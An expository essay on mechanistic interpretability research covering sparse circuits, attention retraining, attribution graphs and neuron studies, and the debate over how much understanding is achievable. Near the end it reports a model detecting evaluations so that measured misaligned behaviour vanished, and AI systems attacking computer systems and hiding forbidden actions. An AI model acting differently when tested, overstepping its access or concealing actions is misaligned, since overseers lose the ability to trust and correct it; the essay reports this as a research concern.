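The last experiment used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so "match the first name's gender" and "use the opposite gender to the second name" always gave the same pronoun. The full model can't be using the second rule, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, against 89 percent otherwise. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points,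 and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the pruned models from these 77 runs used only the second rule, so they gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender.

Normalisation may explain part of this. Removing most nodes shrinks the final vector, and the last normalisation step then scales it back up. A few nodes that contributed very little in the full model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. Generalisation to same-gender sentences improved in one model but got worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole problem.

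Gao and colleagues had already reported that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average. They argued that using averages was still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because the unnatural activity it produces should usually hurt performance. Drori's nonsense task is evidence against this argument, because even if unnatural activity may hurt on average, an algorithm that searches for exceptions can find them.

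The evidence doesn't transfer perfectly, though. Drori replaced removed nodes with zero (zero ablation) instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Averages would have given circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A researcher commenting on the post called the changes in nodes and attention patterns "very crisp" evidence, but was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found that it gives larger ones. Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

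Another commenter, who had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of circuits, proposed that after the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary should choose which of the others to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that relies on removed nodes cancelling out would then fail. This test resembles the worst-case ablations in the proofs about Max-of-K, and would probably need limits on the adversary for the same reason, because an unrestricted adversary can line up harmless noise until it breaks a faithful circuit.

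The criticism applies less to OpenAI's bracket circuit than to its quote circuit. The bracket circuit predicted new errors in the unpruned model, which Drori's unfaithful circuits fail to do. For the quote circuit, Gao and colleagues ran the check on the constant query in the full model and also did experiments that changed individual nodes. This evidence makes their account credible on the test prompts, but they didn't report a comparable prediction about unfamiliar code.

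A small circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 story prompts in another sparse model. When run alone, 14 of the 16 circuits gave the right token at least 95 percent of the probability it had in the full model. Removing the circuit from the full model cut the token's probability at least fivefold for 11 prompts. For some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model has a second way to produce the same token.

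### Single weights on ordinary text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problems of pruning by studying when a single weight matters in the unpruned model, on the full distribution. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for these positions, such as "the token is import or from".

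To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers at least 75 percent of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a good rule on text that the language model hadn't seen:

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, across ten new samples |
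| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to describe even without a chosen task. But on the stricter test, 85 percent or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may follow a rule that the method can't express, because its rules are short programs that test nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

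The study found that one weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while the string is continuing. No rule based only on the current token could describe when this weight matters; the best one scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect. A rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. The original task tests only which quote the model uses when the string is ending, so the nine edges don't explain when the model ends the string.

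### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models are so expensive that their main use may be to explain dense ones. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train a new model as a drawback worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges, which are pairs of linear maps that translate between the two models' vectors. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. In part of the training, the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other, and the loss penalises the sparse model and the bridges if the final prediction differs from the dense model's.

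With four-layer models, they then edited the dense model through the bridge. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its single-quote value, and translated the change into the dense model. The probability of a single quote rose steeply. A second test, which changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked, but less strongly.

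These edits are good evidence that the dense model represents the quote type in a form the bridge can detect. They're weaker evidence about how the dense model selects the opening quote, because they change what is stored at a position without changing how the rest of the model uses it. The bracket experiment is more informative about the mechanism, because if long lists cause the same errors in dense models, those models may also be averaging.

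Gao and colleagues suggest two next steps. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in frontier models. The other is to bridge a frontier model only on a narrow set of safety-relevant inputs, such as those involving deception. They also say that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Another approach starts from the dense model's own weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can then remove these units one at a time, like nodes in a sparse model. At the same approximation accuracy, this method produced circuits with fewer edges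 than methods that train a separate network, and it needed less than 1 percent of the data.

The method has been tested on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, far larger than any weight-sparse model, but the test on that model replaced only one MLP matrix and left the rest of the network dense. The test on GPT-2 small replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, and the nonzero values had to be retrained to stop errors from accumulating. So the method makes individual pieces of a large model easier to take apart, but it doesn't yet give a whole circuit from the attended token to the answer.

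### Retraining a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made the attention sparse while keeping the weights dense. They continued training already trained models with a penalty on attention edges. An edge here is a pair of positions between which a head moves information, whereas Gao and colleagues use the term for a weight.

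Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they added a gate to every pair of positions. The gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on the match between query and key:

P(gate from i to j is open) = σ(q_i · k_j)

output_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij v_j

G_ij is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, A_ij is the usual softmax weight, v_j is the value, and σ turns any number into a probability. A dot product of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and −5 gives 0.007. Training can push a dot product low enough that the gate practically never opens.

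The penalty is the expected number of open gates. Alone, it would close all of them, so the training has a constraint:

minimise the expected number of edges, subject to loss ≤ τ

A multiplier λ, adjusted automatically during training, enforces the limit τ. While the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and training mainly removes edges. If the loss rises above τ, λ grows until the model's predictions recover. This removes as much attention as the chosen loss allows, and nobody has to decide in advance how many tokens each head may read.

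GPT-2 small had an original loss of 3.48 and a limit of 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an original loss of 2.25 and a limit of 2.29. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. A loss increase of 0.02 means that the model gives the right token about 2 percent less probability on average, and an increase of 0.04 means about 4 percent less. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent. On a single H100, training took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo-7B.

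The gated weights don't have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve can close all its gates. This should make attention sinks unnecessary, and they mostly disappeared in the retrained GPT-2. It attends to the first token mainly in its first three layers, and hardly at all from the sixth layer on.

### How many tokens a head still reads

A share of 0.22 percent sounds like less than one token per head, and for GPT-2 it is. But the share depends on the length of the text, and on which pairs of positions Draye and colleagues counted. They don't specify whether the total includes all pairs or only those a head can use, which run from a position to itself or an earlier one. For a text of n tokens there are n² pairs in the first case and n(n + 1)/2 in the second. Dividing the surviving edges by n gives the average number per query, meaning per head and position:

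| Model | Tokens | Edges kept | Per query, all pairs | Per query, usable pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 33 | 16 |

On either count, a GPT-2 head reads nothing at most positions. If a head averages 0.14 edges per query, at most 14 percent of queries can have an edge. When a head does read something, it may often read a single token, though this can't be confirmed from an average. Together, the 144 heads bring in 10 to 20 pieces of information at each position.

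The average head in OLMo-7B attends to one or two tokens per query, which is still close to a single-token explanation. But the model has 1,024 heads, so each position receives roughly 1,100 to 2,300 pieces of information, too many for anyone to follow by hand.

The Llama result comes from a preliminary test of longer texts. The retrained model found a planted fact in 91.9 percent of cases, compared with 91.8 percent for a dense version with the same additional training. Keeping 0.4 percent of edges at this length leaves 16 to 33 tokens per query, too many to explain even one head by a single token. The three models differ in more than text length, so the table doesn't establish how the number of tokens per query grows with length. Still, keeping the same percentage of edges in a longer text leaves more tokens per query, which makes the explanation less simple.

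### Smaller circuits after retraining

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads by how much each affected the answer, then counted how many top-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one needed 9. Those nine show the clean pattern of induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

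The other tasks included choosing a name, choosing a later year and completing a Python docstring. Across tasks and models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Retraining left GPT-2 with only one in 450 of its edges, so almost any circuit would have fewer edges. The reduction in heads is better evidence of simpler computation, though it is modest on some tasks.

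Draye and colleagues also traced features through both versions of GPT-2 on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the retrained model, five heads, all attending from the last token to "large", account for 80 percent of the influence that features for "large" have on the answer "small". The original model needs more than forty heads to reach the same share. Retraining has therefore made selection much easier to describe but, as with "petit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads don't simply copy the attended word.

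The penalty applies only to attention. MLPs are as dense as before and can take over work that attention used to do.

### Whether the retrained model explains the original

Retraining GPT-2 helps show whether it needs such a complicated circuit to choose a name. The retrained model predicts general text almost as well as the original and needs fewer heads for the same tasks, so learning many tasks at once doesn't force a model to use circuits as large as the original's.

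Finding a simple circuit in the retrained model doesn't show that the original model uses it. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and retrained GPT-2 for two tasks, choosing a name and choosing a later year, and found that 40 to 50 percent were the same. They also compared the edges that survived in each retrained head with the strongest edges of the same head in the original. Only 5 to 10 percent matched, against 2 to 5 percent for heads paired at random. They conclude that retraining reorganises the computation, and say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit.

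A circuit found in the retrained model is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers would have to test it there. Similar loss is not enough to confirm it, because two models can be equally accurate on average and still differ on rare cases, such as the sentences GPT-2 gets wrong in the name task.

The difference would matter less if developers used the retrained model in place of the original, because its circuits would then describe the model people use. Weight-sparse models require far too much compute for this. Sparse attention is much closer to practical, since the gates make attention only slightly slower on current hardware and the loss of accuracy was small at 7 billion parameters. No one has tested whether a frontier model could give up as much attention with as small a loss, and Draye and colleagues describe texts of 64,000 tokens or more as an open challenge.

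## Reading whole computations in the largest models

Retraining a model to be simpler changes the thing that researchers set out to explain. They can instead leave the model unchanged and trace one computation from the prompt to the answer. Anthropic published the best-known attempt in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

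### How an attribution graph works

A trace needs units that a person can read. Whole heads and MLPs do too many unrelated jobs, and Ameisen and colleagues thought the same of most single neurons. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with features. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{m→ℓ} a^m

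The first line gives the activity of each feature. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, so only about a hundred features are active at each position. The second line adds up what these features write, to imitate the output of the MLP at layer ℓ. A feature can write to its own layer and every later one, so a concept that the model carries through ten layers may need only one feature. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

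The transcoder only roughly imitates the MLPs it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for the MLPs in an 18-layer test model and used prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely token half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and copy every attention weight from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

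With the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activity of the source and w_{s→t} is the strength of all the direct connections between them. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it supplies 2 units of that feature's input. If the total input is 5, "Texas" accounts for 40 percent of it. An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. The transcoder's errors appear in it as nodes with no inputs.

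Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A pruning algorithm typically removes nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found in the graph that it does this in two steps, by way of Texas, and has also memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The memorised route consists of direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

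The researchers tested the two-step route by changing features in the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

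It also shows a limit of single-token explanations. "Austin" isn't in the prompt, so no head can copy it from there. Some head must carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but that is only part of how the model reaches "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often saw graphs in which the earlier positions matter only in the early layers, while the last position has relevant features in every layer. In such cases, the heads seem to fetch information early, and most of the remaining computation seems to happen at the last position. GPT-2 uses the reverse order on the name task, copying the name last.

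Another example from Lindsey and colleagues does depend heavily on one position. The model wrote a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. Information stored at that position therefore largely determines the rhyme. But the token there is just a line break, so knowing the token wouldn't tell someone which word was coming. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

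### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of a method they built, on prompts they chose. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Transcoder errors are one cause of failure. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. Another cause is that inactive features can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why such a feature was off, but a graph of active features doesn't include that feature.

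The transcoder can also use different steps from the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers of the model, but the cross-layer transcoder collapses this into features in the first layer. To measure such differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the model and in its substitute. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones in the model.

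Attention causes the failures that matter most here. Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that the contributions would add up. If the weights could vary, a feature might change both what a head copies and where it attends, and a single number could no longer describe its effect. But because the weights are fixed, a graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, such as to the first "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt.

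The gap can also make a word look unimportant. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows clear routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, an effect the method doesn't capture.

Including how a head selects tokens adds many terms to an explanation, because each attention score depends on pairs of features. With a hundred features active at each of two positions, one head's score for that pair of positions has 10,000 terms. QK attribution later made these terms readable for some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues warned that looking at one head at a time could mislead if several heads contribute to the same computation.

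### Neurons in models with trillions of parameters

In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that reading a model's computations does not require a second network. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. The claim concerns MLP neurons, which play no direct part in determining which token a head attends to.

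Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These estimates reverse a long-standing view that most neurons are not interpretable. In 2023, the median neuron in a study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

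Cammarata thinks earlier researchers mistook related responses that a neuron developed during training for unrelated ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of training might think these were unrelated. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise.

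For the trillion-parameter scale, Cammarata reports similar results in models such as Kimi K3 and leaves the details to a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give fuller evidence for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It has 35 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, which means that it runs only some of its MLP blocks on each token. They report three main results:

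- Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations in each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss had been 2.0, this would mean giving the right token about 6 percent less probability.
- Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others in its effect on the model. The researchers identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.
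- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. At high activity, it could also simulate the neuron well enough to repair 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it.

The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text seldom resembles the passages that make a given neuron fire. A description as loose as "places in the American West" could therefore pass the test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The simulation is a stricter test because it has to predict activity token by token. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

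In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

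All this makes it more plausible that researchers can read the parts of a large model, but no more plausible that they can already read its computations. People working on ARC's AlgZoo challenge could describe individual neurons in a 432-parameter network but could not account for its accuracy. Describing a neuron also doesn't explain how an attention head selected the position that the neuron's information came from.

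### Connections that do nothing useful

If the units are readable, the next step would be to read the connections between them directly from the weights. Unlike an attribution graph, this would give an explanation that holds for every prompt. Anthropic's researchers tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026).

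Researchers used 4,096 features to imitate a model's MLP, then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit. These effects are called virtual weights because the model never stores them separately. There are about 331 million, and they all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide.

Such a narrow channel creates accidental connections. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.06 (1/√256). With 4,096 tokens on each side, there are nearly 17 million pairs, and a few would reach about a third by chance. Anthropic's researchers call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

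The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to add "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who read the weights in order of size would therefore start with a connection that only makes the model's predictions worse.

The model still correctly outputs "E", although none of its three routes to the output gives "E" the highest score. The direct route from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. But all three give "E" a fairly high score, and these scores add up. For example, if each route adds 3 to "E", 5 to its own top token and nothing to the other routes' top tokens, "E" gets 9 and each of the others gets 5. So even in a one-layer model, someone who looks only at the attention route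 can predict the wrong output.

To separate useful weights from the rest, the researchers measured two quantities. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit, and each token counts toward the variance in proportion to its probability p. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.42 on that prediction. If the token's probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only 0.002. The token "utions" can therefore have a large weight and almost no effect, because other routes make it so unlikely that raising its logit changes the prediction very little.

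Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15 percent is about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. The size of a weight was an unreliable guide to its effect throughout. For example, one feature is active mainly on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. These combine with inputs from attention into a roughly constant amount, so they don't explain when the feature fires.

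This is consistent with Goodfire's results, since Tigges and colleagues trace connections as the model processes actual text, where an accidental weight with no effect would not stand out. But it shows that readable units aren't enough for a readable program. The narrow residual stream would cause the same problem even for perfectly clean neurons. Nobody has made a comparable count for a large model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens, which suggests that interference occurs there too.

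### How far the attention studies reach

Researchers now make claims about neurons in some of the largest open models, but the detailed work on attention covers older or smaller ones. For multiple-choice questions, this work consists mainly of Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla, a model from 2022, the studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, and work on open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Researchers have measured attention sinks in Llama 3.1 405B and ranked retrieval heads in 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but neither result explains how a model chooses a particular answer. Goel and colleagues still used Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied harmful requests in November 2025.

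None of these studies gives a single-token explanation for a frontier model of 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't settle whether such an explanation holds for those models. Companies can study their own models without publishing the results, while outsiders lack the weights and often don't know the design. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the same point about the work on neurons, regretting that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques apply to private architectures. The author still expects at least some of them to transfer.

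### Shortlists and running summaries

The design matters because some recent models no longer use ordinary attention in every layer. An ordinary head stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory in long texts. Open-weight models show two ways to reduce this memory use.

In each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, a small extra component scores all the earlier tokens, and the heads attend only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. To get 99 percent of a head's weight, a token then needs an attention score about 12.2 above the others, compared with 16.4 if the head attended to 128,000 tokens.

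All the heads in a layer share one shortlist. A token left off it gets a weight of exactly zero, however well it matches a head's query. Experiments with prompts of fewer than 2,048 tokens would not reveal this, because the whole prompt fits on the shortlist. The sentences about Mary and John and nearly all multiple-choice questions are that short.

Qwen3-Next, another open model from 2025, replaces softmax attention with a running summary in three of every four layers. In the simplest version of this idea, a head keeps one matrix S and adds each new token to it:

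S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t = Σ_j (k_j · q_t) v_j

The sum resembles ordinary attention, with k_j · q_t in place of the attention weight. But without softmax these numbers can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so a strong match for one token doesn't reduce the weight on the others. The matrix also has limited capacity. If keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another, and with more keys than that, reading one value brings in traces of others.

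Qwen3-Next uses a more elaborate rule. It lets the old matrix fade, and partly erases what was stored under a similar key before it writes the new value:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Suppose such a head stores "Sally" under a key for "the word after Aunt", and the text later mentions Aunt Maria. If α and β both equal 1 and the key has length 1, "Maria" replaces "Sally". At the next "Aunt", the head can retrieve only "Maria", while an ordinary head could still attend to either name.

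A researcher can still calculate how much "Sally" contributes to a later output, but that contribution depends on every token the head has processed since. Much of the selection also happens when the head writes to the matrix, before the model has processed the question. It is therefore misleading to say that the head looked back and picked this token. A correct description would have to include what the head kept and what it overwrote.

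The remaining quarter of the layers in Qwen3-Next use softmax attention, so single-token explanations are still possible there. But they may be less informative, because the vector at the attended position can contain summaries of everything before it. Barez and colleagues list whether interpretability methods transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in the field.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

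Researchers disagree about how much of this gap they can close and whether closing it is the best use of their time. Gao and colleagues, who are on the ambitious side, mainly hope to train one moderate-sized weight-sparse model that people can understand completely. They argue that a fully interpreted model at the level of GPT-3 could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition.

This plan is appealing because researchers could learn about frontier models without having to untangle one first, much as biologists have learned a great deal about other animals from fruit flies. But the sparse circuits found so far do very small jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, responding to the work, asked how it would extend to circuits for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions", which presumably take more than a few neurons and attention channels.

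ARC argues for ambition because some failures are too rare for testing to reveal. An explanation that leaves out a fifth of the behaviour could easily miss them. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that finding no problem in a model with their attribution graphs would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could so easily have missed one.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up the ambitious goal as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. Their leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Without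 needing to know which tokens any head attended to, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

Nanda and colleagues are most persuasive about their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as how accurately these reconstruct a model's activity, but they could not tell from better scores whether they understood the model any better. They learned more by testing predictions that could fail. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few readable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but mostly these did not. Single-token explanations can be judged the same way. A diagram that merely looks like copying would not pass this test, but Goel and colleagues' account of harmful requests does, because it led to a change that restored most of the right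 answers.

They don't claim that reverse engineering is useless or that it can't succeed with more time. A commenter on their post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so demanding a practical route to impact may steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. This is a fair point about science in general, but it is weaker if powerful AI arrives before the discoveries do.

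Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda's team in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. Their best argument is that compressing a model into an explanation a person can hold in mind must leave things out. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If it covered everything the model does, they reason, a far smaller model could have done the same work. The explanation will leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

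This argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph is hard to answer. It applies less to a single behaviour, because a sentence about how a model copies a name doesn't have to compress the rest of the model. But even there, a short explanation omits unusual cases, such as GPT-2's errors with names and the Max-of-K network's trouble with repeated 62s. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the Chinchilla study, which took months and produced an explanation that held up less well when the labels changed.

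They would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to control a model's behaviour. In practice, this is close to what Nanda's team recommends. The edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of this approach. Their claim that interpretability has had roughly no returns is harder to defend. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several counterexamples, one of which directly involves attention. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, which are networks that keep a running summary of the text.

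Anthropic, which did more than any other company to promote full decomposition, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus primarily on understanding networks completely by breaking them into readable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. Much of this work investigates incidents after they happen. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

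These reasons are mainly about urgency, and they would hold even if full decomposition were possible in the long run. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People then have less text to read, so they need internal explanations more. Single-token explanations also become less informative, because more of the computation happens inside one pass, between the token that a head attends to and the answer.
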